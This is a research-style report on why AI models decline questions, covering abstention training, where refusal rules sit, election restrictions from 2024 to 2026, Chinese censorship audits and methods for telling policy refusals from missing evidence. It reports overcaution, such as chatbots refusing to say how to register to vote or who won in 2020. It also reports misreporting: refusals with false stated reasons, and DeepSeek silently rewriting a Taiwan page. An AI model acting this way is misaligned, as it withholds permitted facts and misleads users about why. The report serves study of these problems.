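Training a model on examples in which the right response is "I don't know" can fail to make it abstain more often. Joren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient context. On one set of questions, the model's abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% after training, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. A version trained on answers alone never abstained, so the 400 examples had some effect, but the other 1,600 taught the model to answer and had a stronger effect.

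Baidya had more success training a Mistral model of the same size to choose between answering, asking the user and abstaining. The trained model recognised 58.1% of the cases that called for abstention, compared with 13.3% for an ordinary retrieval system, and the rate of hallucinated answers fell from 42.7% to 33.8%.

Trust-Align, introduced by Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, trains abstention and citation together. Its training data consists of 19,000 questions, each with a set of documents, a preferred response and a rejected one:

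1. The researchers combined questions with relevant and irrelevant documents, so that some sets supported an answer and others did not.
2. If the documents supported an answer, GPT-4 wrote the preferred response from the known facts and their citations. If they did not, the preferred response was a refusal.
3. The rejected responses were real mistakes by a smaller model. They included wrong answers, missed and needless abstentions, redundant citations and citations that did not support the claim.
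4. Training then made the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, a method called direct preference optimisation.

The researchers compared Trust-Align with FRONT, a method that trains models to cite well but leaves them answering almost every question. They used F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, Llama 3 8B trained with Trust-Align scored 65.5 for deciding when to answer and 88.3 for citations. The same model trained with FRONT scored 41.6 and 66.1.

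Learning to abstain also seems to have improved the citations, because a model that answers without support in its documents has nothing suitable to cite. When the researchers removed the unanswerable questions from the training data, the model answered every test question and its citation score fell from 88.3 to 81.4.

Preference training may work better than imitation, but the evidence is mixed. In RefusalBench, OLMo 2 models of every size had higher refusal accuracy with preference training than versions trained only to imitate good responses. In the Trust-Align experiments, preference training usually improved citations but did not consistently improve decisions about when to answer.

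### What fewer wrong answers cost

Trust-Align reduced missed abstentions partly by accepting more needless ones. For Llama 3.2 3B, the published scores on the same ambiguous questions are detailed enough to work out both:

| Training method | Missed abstentions | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONT | 301 of 338 (89%) | 8 of 610 (1%) |
| Trust-Align | 195 of 338 (58%) | 67 of 610 (11%) |

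Trust-Align prevented 106 missed abstentions but added 59 needless ones. Whether that is an improvement overall depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If we assume for simplicity that answers are right when the documents support them and wrong otherwise, it is an improvement when the penalty exceeds 59 ÷ 106, or about 0.56 points, which corresponds to a threshold t of about 0.36. A medical assistant should have a much higher threshold, while someone looking for film recommendations might prefer the model that nearly always answers.

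Raising the threshold for answering prevents more wrong answers but also withholds more right ones, whereas a better signal of which answers are wrong can reduce both errors. Setiawan's two memory checks let through almost the same share of misleading questions, 13.3% and 14.0%, but one lost 49.8% of the right answers and the other 31.0%. Joren and colleagues combined a model's stated confidence with a separate judgement of whether the context was sufficient. On some sets of questions, the model's answers were more accurate than with confidence alone, and it answered no fewer questions.

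## Declining because of a policy

An assistant may decline a question because of a policy even when the pages it retrieved answer the question in full, so better search results would not help the user. The rule can be in one of several places, and its location affects what the user sees and what evidence of the rule remains.

### Where a rule can sit

| Place | What triggers it | What the user sees | What trace it leaves |
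|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A request like those the model learned to decline | A refusal in varying words | The model also declines without any added instructions |
| Published behaviour document | Nothing directly, since it guides the other layers | Nothing | The text, which anyone can compare with the replies |
| System prompt | A subject covered by the standing instructions | A refusal, a neutral reply or a changed choice of sources | The same model behaves differently without the prompt |
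| Input or output filter | A score above a set limit | An error, a stock phrase or a reply that breaks off | An error code or identical wording each time |
| List of blocked names or sites | An exact name or web domain | An abrupt stop for a name, usually nothing for a site | Failure at the same word, or a site that never appears |
| Operator's limit on scope | A question outside the product's purpose | A redirection to the product's own subject | The same model answers in other products |

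A company can use several of these layers for one subject. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewards Claude during training for giving different political viewpoints equal depth and rigour. This principle comes from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. System prompts add instructions on political neutrality to every conversation on Claude.ai, and automated classifiers look for breaches of the usage policy. When someone asks about registration or polling places, the product also shows a banner linking to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter service. A banner can appear alongside an answer, so a company can point users to a reliable source without withholding the answer.

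Anthropic tested these rules with 300 harmful election requests, such as requests to write misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. The legitimate requests matter because a model that declined everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. But the examples Anthropic gives are mostly writing tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how often Claude declines factual questions about candidates.

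Documents that set out how an AI model should behave contain duties to answer as well as limits. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company's Model Spec commits ChatGPT to being objective by default, and OpenAI designs the model not to conceal relevant facts to nudge the user. Refusing to state an election result would therefore be hard to reconcile with these commitments. However, they show only what OpenAI intends, and a trained model may not follow them.

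A system prompt can restrict sources as well as topics. In February 2025, users of Grok 3, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking because they thought it would help. He said xAI reversed it once users pointed it out.

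An instruction like this can make a policy look like a lack of evidence. An assistant that ignores every page containing an allegation could accurately report that none of the pages it relied on supports the allegation. Users found the instruction because Grok displayed its reasoning and xAI had left the prompt readable. If xAI had hidden both, users would have seen only an answer with some sources missing. Babuschkin's explanation may be true, but if so, one employee could change which evidence the product used without anyone else's approval.

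Filters can check the user's message, the model's reply or both. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) recorded errors that these filters can produce in developer interfaces. GPT-5 sometimes returned an error stating that OpenAI had limited access to the content "for safety reasons". DeepSeek's error read "Content Exists Risk" and classed the request as invalid, although the request was correctly formatted. Such an error is better evidence of a rule than a refusal in ordinary prose is, because it comes from the software around the model.

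A list of blocked names can be a crude way to enforce a policy. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". The same happened with a few other names, including the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain and the Australian mayor Brian Hood. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake and removed that block, but it did not explain each of the others. Hood had threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely said he was guilty in a bribery case that he had helped to expose, so OpenAI probably blocked his name to avoid another false statement.

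The names still worked in OpenAI's developer interface, which suggests that the block was in the consumer product and not in the model. The block also affected everyone who shared a listed name. Ars Technica pointed out that it could disrupt search too, because a website could stop ChatGPT from processing a page by putting a blocked name in the text.

A blocked website is much harder to notice than a declined question, because the search step drops the site's pages before the model reads them and the answer cites other sites. OpenAI removed Reddit and Quora from WebGPT's results in this way.

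The operator, the company that builds a product on someone else's model, can also limit which topics the product covers. An airline might tell its assistant to discuss only flights and baggage, so the assistant would decline a question about income tax that the same model would answer in another product. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should by default tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so that they know to ask elsewhere.

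### Election restrictions in 2024

In early 2024, there was a reasonable case for having chatbots decline election questions. Fortune (2024) reported on a workshop whose participants tested five models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, on basic questions such as where to vote. The participants rated more than half of the responses inaccurate and 40% harmful.

Google chose to restrict election-related questions to its Gemini chatbot "out of an abundance of caution", according to CNBC's March 2024 report *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*. The restriction covered far more than disputed or partisan questions. When Tech Monitor asked how to register to vote in the UK, Gemini said it was still learning how to answer and suggested trying Google Search. It gave the same reply to a question about whether Joe Biden should win a second term. The reply implied that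 Gemini was unable to answer, although Google had announced that it was restricting such questions.

Google later extended the restrictions to its other generative products, including AI Overviews and AI summaries of YouTube live chats, according to Tom's Guide's *Google just made a major change to its AI search engine*.

Microsoft also restricted Copilot. In June 2024, Wired reported that both Copilot and Gemini refused to say who had won the 2020 US presidential election, and that Copilot told users it could not respond to the topic. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. AlgorithmWatch, a research organisation that studied chatbots during German state elections that autumn, reports that its work led to substantially more reliable safeguards against election misinformation for people using Copilot in German.

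### What assistants did in the 2026 midterms

By the US midterm elections of November 2026, the largest developers had mostly replaced blanket restrictions with data from outside organisations. OpenAI connected ChatGPT to Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting rules with election officials, and to live vote counts from the Associated Press. Google announced similar data from the same two organisations for AI Mode (the chatbot in Google Search), AI Overviews and the Gemini app (Richardson, 2026, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*). Anthropic relied more on web search. In its tests on more than 600 midterm questions, Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time.

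A June 2026 audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, indicates that the models themselves seldom declined. The audit, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), put 2,400 prompts to six models with web search. The prompts covered ten states and were in English and Spanish. Most were ordinary voting questions, and a quarter were leading questions built on false or misleading claims, such as those about noncitizen voting.

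Almost none of the English responses can have been refusals, which the researchers counted separately. For ordinary questions, 71% of the responses were accurate and complete and 29% were incomplete, outdated or wrong, which leaves almost nothing for refusals. For the 300 leading questions, 91% of the responses refuted the claim and four affirmed it. About 20 more were vague replies from Gemini 3.5 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark, so at most about four could have been refusals.

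These figures may not describe what voters saw. The researchers reached five of the models through developer interfaces, which may lack the system prompts, filters and election safeguards of the consumer products. They tested the sixth, Muse Spark, through Meta's consumer chatbot, and at most one of its 50 replies to leading questions in English was a refusal.

Copilot must also have been answering election questions by autumn, because auditors counted the partisan sites in its answers.

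AI assistants still often declined to give voting advice. Evertune, a company that monitors brands in AI answers, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features whom to vote for, and none named a candidate. *LLMs as voting advice machines* tested models with prompts from people who described their political leanings. Gemini 3 Flash declined to recommend a party 91.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 66.7%. No model recommended the Republicans to a Democratic-leaning user or the Democrats to a Republican-leaning one, so the models could evidently match voters to parties but often declined to recommend one.

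Users could sometimes get chatbots to recommend a candidate despite this rule. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles who asked Claude for strategic options in the mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (McQue, 2026) also reports that chatbots were recommending candidates shortly before the midterms. Whether chatbots followed the rule seems to have depended heavily on how people phrased the request.

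### The missing winner of 2020

A week before the midterms, Google's AI Mode would not tell American users who had won the 2020 presidential election. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) describes screenshots in which AI Mode answered that Donald Trump had won in 2016 and 2024, but directed users who asked about 2020 to the Federal Election Commission's official results. Google's Gemini app named Joe Biden when Katz (2026) tried it for *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, so Google had the information.

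Google blamed a "technical gap". It said its systems check answers about recent elections against news articles or AP data, and answers about older elections against historical records. Google said this check had failed for 2020 and for the 2022 Senate races. By the following morning, AI Mode was naming Biden as the winner in 2020.

Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, presents mixed evidence about Google's account. The first screenshot to circulate showed AI Mode declining to say whether Senator Lisa Murkowski, who last ran in 2022, was up for re-election. That fits Google's account better than a rule meant to hide Biden's victory. But journalists who connected through Canada, France, Russia or Taiwan got a direct answer, and Google did not explain why. Either a check that ran only for American users or a rule written for them would produce this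 pattern. Molloy thinks the check probably broke and AI Mode defaulted to telling people to look up the answer, but notes that nobody outside Google can confirm this.

If Google's account is right, a small gap in a database led to a refusal on one of the most disputed subjects in American politics, because a rule required confirmation from those particular records. The web has ample evidence of who won in 2020, so this was not an ordinary case of insufficient evidence.

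### Refusals to repeat Wikipedia

A model may refuse an election question because the evidence is missing or conflicting, and this is hard to rule out. Dai and colleagues largely avoided this problem by giving the model the text and asking it to repeat it. They collected 3,121 English Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and put the words "repeat after me:" before each one. They ran the test without search, roughly every two weeks from July to September 2025. They also translated the pages into Chinese for DeepSeek.

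| System | Pages refused | Refused on China-sensitive topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.4% | 5.2% |

The filter row shows the pages that OpenAI's filter flagged as harmful. Violence accounted for 81.5% of the flags. One flagged passage was about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

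Social issues probably don't explain the gap in refusal rates between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. Without those refusals, both models' rates would be between 1.1% and 1.2%. This explanation assumes that length was the real reason, which Dai and colleagues doubt. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, citing its "extraordinary length", but it repeated more than 380 longer pages.

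Other stated reasons were equally unreliable. In some refusals, the reason given was copyright, although Wikipedia's licence permits copying with attribution. In others, it was that the model could not verify recent events, although the same model repeated other pages about events after its training. The model generates a refusal as it generates any other text, so the stated reason may not have contributed to the refusal.

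The study also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20% in early September 2025, the week Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication. The rise came from only two pages, and GPT-5's stated reason for refusing was that they contained medical instructions or dangerous details of procedures. GPT-4.1's rate reached 30% shortly afterwards.

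Because models vary from run to run, Dai and colleagues sent some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model explicitly refused "History of abortion" all 100 times, "Abortion" 88 times and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, but never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It had not refused "Anti-abortion movements" in the earlier rounds, so a single test can miss a page that the model refuses most of the time. The repeats are good evidence that GPT-4.1 had become more restrictive about abortion, but not that the change was connected to the Texas bill.

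Repeating a long text is an unusual request, so a model that will not copy a page about abortion may still answer questions about it. But the refusal rates leave out replies that avoided the task without openly refusing. Some summarised the page, removed parts of it or stopped partway through. When given a page about Taiwan, DeepSeek produced a different text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China", a substitution that a reader without the original could not have detected.

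### Rules set by a state

DeepSeek's high refusal rate on China-sensitive topics has a legal background. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023, and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. They must also prevent content that many other countries restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism.

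A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 sets a test for these general duties. The provider compiles at least 500 questions that the service should refuse and at least 500 that it should not, including questions about China's political system, history and culture. The service must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. A provider therefore has to train or filter the model precisely enough to separate acceptable questions about China from forbidden ones, because a service that declined them all would fail the test.

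In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared Chinese and non-Chinese models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers when they did reply.

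A deliberate rule is the more likely cause of most of DeepSeek's refusals, though missing training data could also produce such a gap. The Chinese internet is censored, so a model trained on it may have seen little about some events. But in Pan and Xu's results, the country where a model was developed mattered more than the language of the question. Dai and colleagues supplied the text, so the model needed no knowledge of its own, and they found almost the same refusal rate in English and Chinese. Missing training data cannot easily explain that result, and the explicit error messages are further evidence of a rule.

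### The case for topic rules

One argument for topic rules is that errors on some subjects do too much harm. Muse Spark twice gave November 4 as the date of the 2026 midterms, a day late, and anyone who relied on it would have missed the election. De la Fuente and colleagues judged that 12% of the English responses to ordinary voting questions could seriously mislead a voter. In a Forum AI study, nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

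High stakes justify a high threshold for answering, but banning the whole topic amounts to setting the threshold t at 1, so the assistant declines even when it is almost certainly right. With better data, the assistant may make fewer errors without withholding correct answers. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines, polling places and lists of candidates differ by state, county or precinct. An assistant therefore needs current local records to get them right.

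But supplied data does not prevent every error. In a Washington Post test, six chatbots wrote more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses across the United States (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, despite OpenAI's arrangement with Democracy Works. A rule to decline only requests for full lists of local candidates would have prevented that error and still let ChatGPT explain how to register to vote.

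Companies also have legal duties. A Chinese provider that ignored the 2023 measures could lose its right to operate, and a false accusation against a living person can be defamatory in many countries. One objection is that companies often restrict more than the law requires, because refusing does them little harm compared with a lawsuit, which could be very expensive. Dai and colleagues call this "collateral censorship". GPT-5, for example, would not repeat Wikipedia's page on the Weinstein effect, the wave of sexual misconduct allegations that followed those against Harvey Weinstein, on the ground that it might be defamatory. A legal duty is also not an adequate justification to someone who objects to the law itself.

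The argument from neutrality is strongest for voting advice. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few assistants, so even a slight lean in their recommendations could affect a close election. An assistant can avoid this by describing the candidates and leaving the choice to the voter. But declining to answer isn't neutral when the question has a factual answer. AI Mode's replies named the winner of the two elections that Trump won but not the winner of the one he lost, which looked partisan whatever the cause.

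The least controversial reason for a rule against answering some questions is that the product has a narrow purpose. Few people would expect a bank's assistant to discuss abortion, and keeping it to banking makes it cheaper to test and harder to misuse. The argument weakens as the product's purpose broadens, and it does little to justify gaps in what a general search assistant or the US government's America.gov chatbot will answer. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the America.gov chatbot answered some users' questions about the 2020 election and refused to answer other users' questions about it.

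### The case against them

The most direct objection is that topic rules withhold settled facts that nobody needs protection from, such as the name of a past president or how to register to vote. Defenders can reply that the user loses little, since the refusal usually links to an official source. That was a fair reply in 2024, when Gemini sent people to an ordinary search engine. It is weaker for AI Mode, which people reach through the search engine itself. It also fails for anyone who takes the refusal as a sign that an election result is still in doubt.

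Critics also object that companies apply the rules unevenly. Brookings gave seven chatbots two quizzes designed to place people on a partisan scale. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer, while the guardrails on the others were easy to get around. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% over two weeks in August 2025, but GPT-5's did not rise.

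Some unevenness is harmless or even desirable. Companies may reasonably disagree about how cautious to be, and a page with drug dosages carries risks that a page about skilled workers does not. Some unevenness is also due to chance, since GPT-4.1 refused 5.5% of the pages in some rounds but repeated them in others. These reasons don't justify a rule that treats comparable facts about two parties differently. Companies could look for such cases before release by asking the same question about each party.

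The last objection is that when the reason for declining is hidden, users cannot challenge the rule or allow for it, and they may conclude that the information does not exist. Outside monitoring is a partial remedy, but it is expensive. Dai and colleagues estimate that running their test weekly on three models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year in fees alone, and up to a hundred times as much with enough repeats to measure random variation.

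Companies have a good reason to keep some details secret, because a published list of filter terms would show people how to evade the filter. A false accusation might also spread further if the assistant explained why it would not discuss the person accused. But an assistant can still disclose that a rule exists. For example, it can say "I'm not allowed to discuss candidates in this election" without revealing how a filter works, and the user then knows to look elsewhere.

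## Testing from outside whether a refusal comes from policy or evidence

Companies seldom disclose the rules that make their assistants decline, so outsiders have to infer them from the replies. Researchers label each reply, then change the topic or the evidence and check whether the assistant declines more or less often.

### Labelling the replies

In their study of abstention and refusal, Lim and colleagues had a language model judge whether each reply expressed an evidential reason for not answering, such as missing information, uncertainty or a false premise. The model also judged, separately, whether the reply gave any concrete answer, right or wrong. A reply can do both, or neither, as with "I can't help with that." A refusal counts as abstention only if it includes an evidential reason.

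A third question is whether the reply openly declines, which distinguishes bare refusals from deflections. The table applies all three questions to a made-up query about who won a village flower show in 1998.

| Label | Evidential reason? | Concrete answer? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | No | Yes | Ruth Bell won. |
| Partial answer | Yes | Yes | The pages disagree, but it was probably Ruth Bell. |
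| Evidential abstention | Yes | No | The pages don't name the winner. |
| Bare refusal | No | No | I can't help with that. |
| Deflection | No | No | Flower shows are a fine village tradition. |

A refusal that cites a rule, such as "I don't discuss elections", belongs with the bare refusals here because it gives no evidential reason.

These labels describe the wording of a reply, not its cause. If a rule makes an assistant say falsely that it couldn't find reliable information, the judge would still label the reply an evidential abstention.

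To check the judge, Lim and colleagues had people label 200 replies, and the two sets of labels agreed 89% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The judge labelled 44% of the replies as abstentions, and the people labelled 46%. If both had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed about half the time (0.44 × 0.46 + 0.56 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50). Their actual agreement was about 0.39 higher than that, out of a possible 0.50, so kappa is about 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's mistakes included labelling some direct answers as abstentions.

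Deflection is harder to label consistently. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, count a reply as a refusal if it only sends the user to official channels, but not if it gives part of the requested help with heavy qualifications. Their two AI reviewers disagreed on 13.5% of the replies. Settling those cases raised the overall refusal rate from 42.9% to 45.8%, and the study's main effect from 58.7 to 62.2 percentage points. Labelling decisions can therefore shift a result by a few points, which matters little for an effect this large but could create or hide a small one.

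### When an audit discards the refusals

Many bias audits remove refusals before scoring, on the reasonable ground that "I can't assist with that request" contains nothing to score. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) examined what this leaves out by collecting 720 replies from three small open models to prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Some prompts asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person, and others asked what action to take, such as whether to help with housing.

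All 154 confirmed refusals came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a standard audit would have discarded all of them. On the prompts about feelings, the model refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15. On the prompts about actions, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76.

Putting the refusals back made the bias scores more misleading. On the first set of prompts, Bias-Lexicon, which looks for words on a list, had scored replies about North Koreans 2.16 times as high for bias as replies about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 1.95, because a polite refusal contains few words from the list. This made the model's treatment of the group it refused more often look less biased. Another word list, HurtLex, showed a larger gap, but only because it contains "can", which matched the start of "can't".

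A search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe missed 20 refusals that used a curly one. Without a correction, the ratio for the second set of prompts would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

Kashif and colleagues recommend publishing each group's refusal rate next to the content scores, and using a separate category for replies that begin with a disclaimer and then answer. Their ratios describe one small model, but discarding refusals is a problem in audits of search assistants too. An assistant that answers only the 10 easiest of 100 election questions could have perfect accuracy in an audit that drops the other 90.

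### Crossing evidence with topic

A refusal could be due to the topic, the evidence or both, so a test has to vary them separately. Suppose researchers suspect that an assistant has a rule against discussing election candidates. They write 50 questions about candidates, such as when one joined the town council. For each, they write a question of the same form about a museum director, such as when the director joined the museum's board. They supply pages of similar length, age and quality for both questions.

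They then make a second version of every set of pages with the answer removed. This gives four cells of 50 prompts, and the invented results below show how many the assistant declined:

| Supplied pages | Restricted topic (candidates) | Neutral topic (museum directors) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the answer | 20 (40%) | 2 (4%) | 36 points |
| Do not contain it | 41 (82%) | 35 (70%) | 12 points |

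The first row is the central comparison. The evidence is sufficient for both topics, yet the assistant declines 36 percentage points more often when the question is about a candidate. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would typically vary between samples of questions, is

√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 50 + 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.075

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 15 points, either side of the estimate, from about 21 to 51 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. With 200 prompts per cell and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 29 to 43 points. Asking the same 50 questions four times each would help less, because repeats measure how much the assistant's answers to those questions vary, not how it treats other questions.

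The second row shows whether the assistant responds to evidence. On the neutral topic, removing the answer raises refusals from 4% to 70%, so this assistant does abstain when its pages are inadequate. If the rate had stayed at 4%, lack of evidence would be an unlikely reason for any of its refusals. Real assistants can also refuse this rarely when evidence is missing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 declined in at most 2.3% of cases when Chandradevan and colleagues removed the answering passages without telling the models to abstain.

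The restricted column helps to show what kind of rule is at work. Under a complete ban on discussing candidates, the assistant would decline nearly every question about them in both rows. Here the rate rises from 40% to 82%, so evidence still matters. One possibility is that a rule blocks a fixed share r of the questions, whatever the evidence, and the assistant treats the rest like neutral questions. If e is the rate of refusal on the neutral topic, then

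rate on the restricted topic = r + (1 − r) × e

In the first row, 0.40 = r + (1 − r) × 0.04, which gives r = 0.375. The formula then predicts 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.70, or about 81%, for the second row, which is close to the 82% in the table. A much higher rate, such as 96%, would suggest that the assistant also reacts more strongly to missing evidence when the subject is a candidate.

The second row by itself would be a poor test of the rule. The assistant would refuse most of those questions even without the rule, so the 12-point difference has an interval of about −5 to 29 points. Researchers who tested only questions with little available evidence could easily miss a rule.

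Another possible explanation for the 36 points is that the company requires stronger evidence to answer questions about candidates, so two ordinary pages are enough for a museum director but not for a politician. The researchers could test this by adding an official record that confirms the answer. If refusals about candidates then fall from 20 to about 3, the assistant needed better evidence. If they stay near 20, a rule against the topic is more likely.

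The statistical interval also assumes that the pairs are well matched. If more of the questions about candidates involve accusations of crime, for example, the assistant may be reacting to the accusations rather than the election.

### The same request in three places

Liu and colleagues come closest to running the first row of this test on real models. They varied the topic but not the evidence, and asked for help with political activities rather than factual answers. They wrote 216 political requests in English by combining 18 subjects with three settings: China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place. In one set, a citizen wants to organise a peaceful, lawful strike over a new minimum-wage policy in Guangzhou and Wuhan, in Lyon and Marseille, or in the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale. Only the names of the places and government change.

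They tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). The table shows the share of requests that each group refused:

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The fictional places control for unfamiliar settings. The Chinese models refused requests about Riverton and Lyon at similar rates, so the 62-point gap is specific to China. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but sent the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

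The matched requests gave a much clearer result than a broader comparison in the same study. In that comparison, the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. But a difference that big could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.243), and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues excluded GPT-4o and Gemini. Matched requests let researchers compare each model with itself, which avoids the many other differences between groups of models.

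The requests match in wording, but their consequences may differ. Organising a strike in China can put a person in much more danger than organising one in France, even if the prompt describes it as lawful. A model might therefore decline partly to protect the user, which could help explain why the American models also refused more requests about China. The study does not show that Chinese regulation caused the pattern, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that it does.

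Other comparisons in the same paper suggest that simple caution only partly explains the refusals. Half of the requests asked for help organising other people, and half for help with research or writing that the user would do alone. The Chinese models refused 59.7% of the first group and 32.6% of the second. Even when requests supported the government, the models refused 53.7% of those for organising and 23.6% of those for writing. When the organising had no political content, such as recruiting volunteers for a book drive, it raised refusals by only 8 percentage points.

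#### Checking whether the model can tell the difference

The Chinese models refused 42% of requests for help with writing that criticised a government and involved nobody else. They might have misclassified the criticism as an attempt to organise people. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave the same models Chinese versions of the requests and asked only whether each one involved organising others.

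Three of the models completed this task without refusing, and they correctly labelled 95.2% of the critical writing requests as not involving organisation. Misunderstanding the requests is therefore a poor explanation for their refusals. They also refused 20.6% of the requests they had labelled as not organising anyone. That figure is provisional because it combines labels from the Chinese versions with refusals from the English ones.

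The fourth model, Doubao, refused even to label 61 of 72 prompts about political organising in China, so the check could not show whether it understood them. It labelled all the non-political requests.

Researchers could adapt this method to search assistants. After an assistant declines a question, a researcher could give it the same pages in a new conversation and ask only whether they contain the answer. If it answers yes and identifies the right sentence, a failure to find the evidence is unlikely to explain the refusal. The new conversation matters because a recent refusal may bias the assistant toward an answer consistent with it.

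### Taking the politics out of a prompt

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish refusals due to political censorship from refusals due to safety by removing a prompt's political content. They built 3,600 prompts, half from tweets that the platform or a government had censored and half from a collection of prompts on subjects sensitive in China, which they adapted to other countries. GPT-4o then extracted each prompt's topics, and the researchers put them into a standard question asking whether the model could answer questions about them.

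| Model | Refused original | Refused reworded | Failed replies to reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% | 87.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (70B distilled version) | 25.8% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 0% |

The refusal rates exclude failed replies, which are irrelevant, nonsensical, or repeat the prompt. Every model refused the reworded prompts less often, but those prompts also ask for much less, since a model can comply by saying yes without discussing the subject. A request for a speech against a government and a question about whether the model can discuss that government differ in much more than their political content. The reworded prompts may also still be political, since their topics come from political prompts.

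Yadav and colleagues also interpret the results in two conflicting ways. In their introduction, they treat a fall in refusals as a sign of political censorship, because the model complies once the political content is removed. In their method, they count the refusals that remain as censorship. Llama 3.3 70B, whose refusals fell from 32.5% to 0.9%, would be the most censored model by the first standard and the least censored by the second.

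The result for Llama 3.1 8B is particularly unreliable. Its replies to 87.1% of the reworded prompts failed, so its refusal rate of 26.7% applies only to the remaining 13%. Complete refusals made up 3.5% of all its replies.

In a second approach, the researchers tried to erase the concept of politics from the internal activations of two small models while leaving the prompts unchanged. The refusal rate fell from 63.1% to 14.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.0% to 9.4% for OLMo 7B. This method avoids changing the task and is better evidence that political content contributed to the refusals. But it requires access to the model's internals, and the erasure may have caused other damage. A safety filter that the researchers treated the same way stopped producing usable output.

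### An election question answered one day and declined the next

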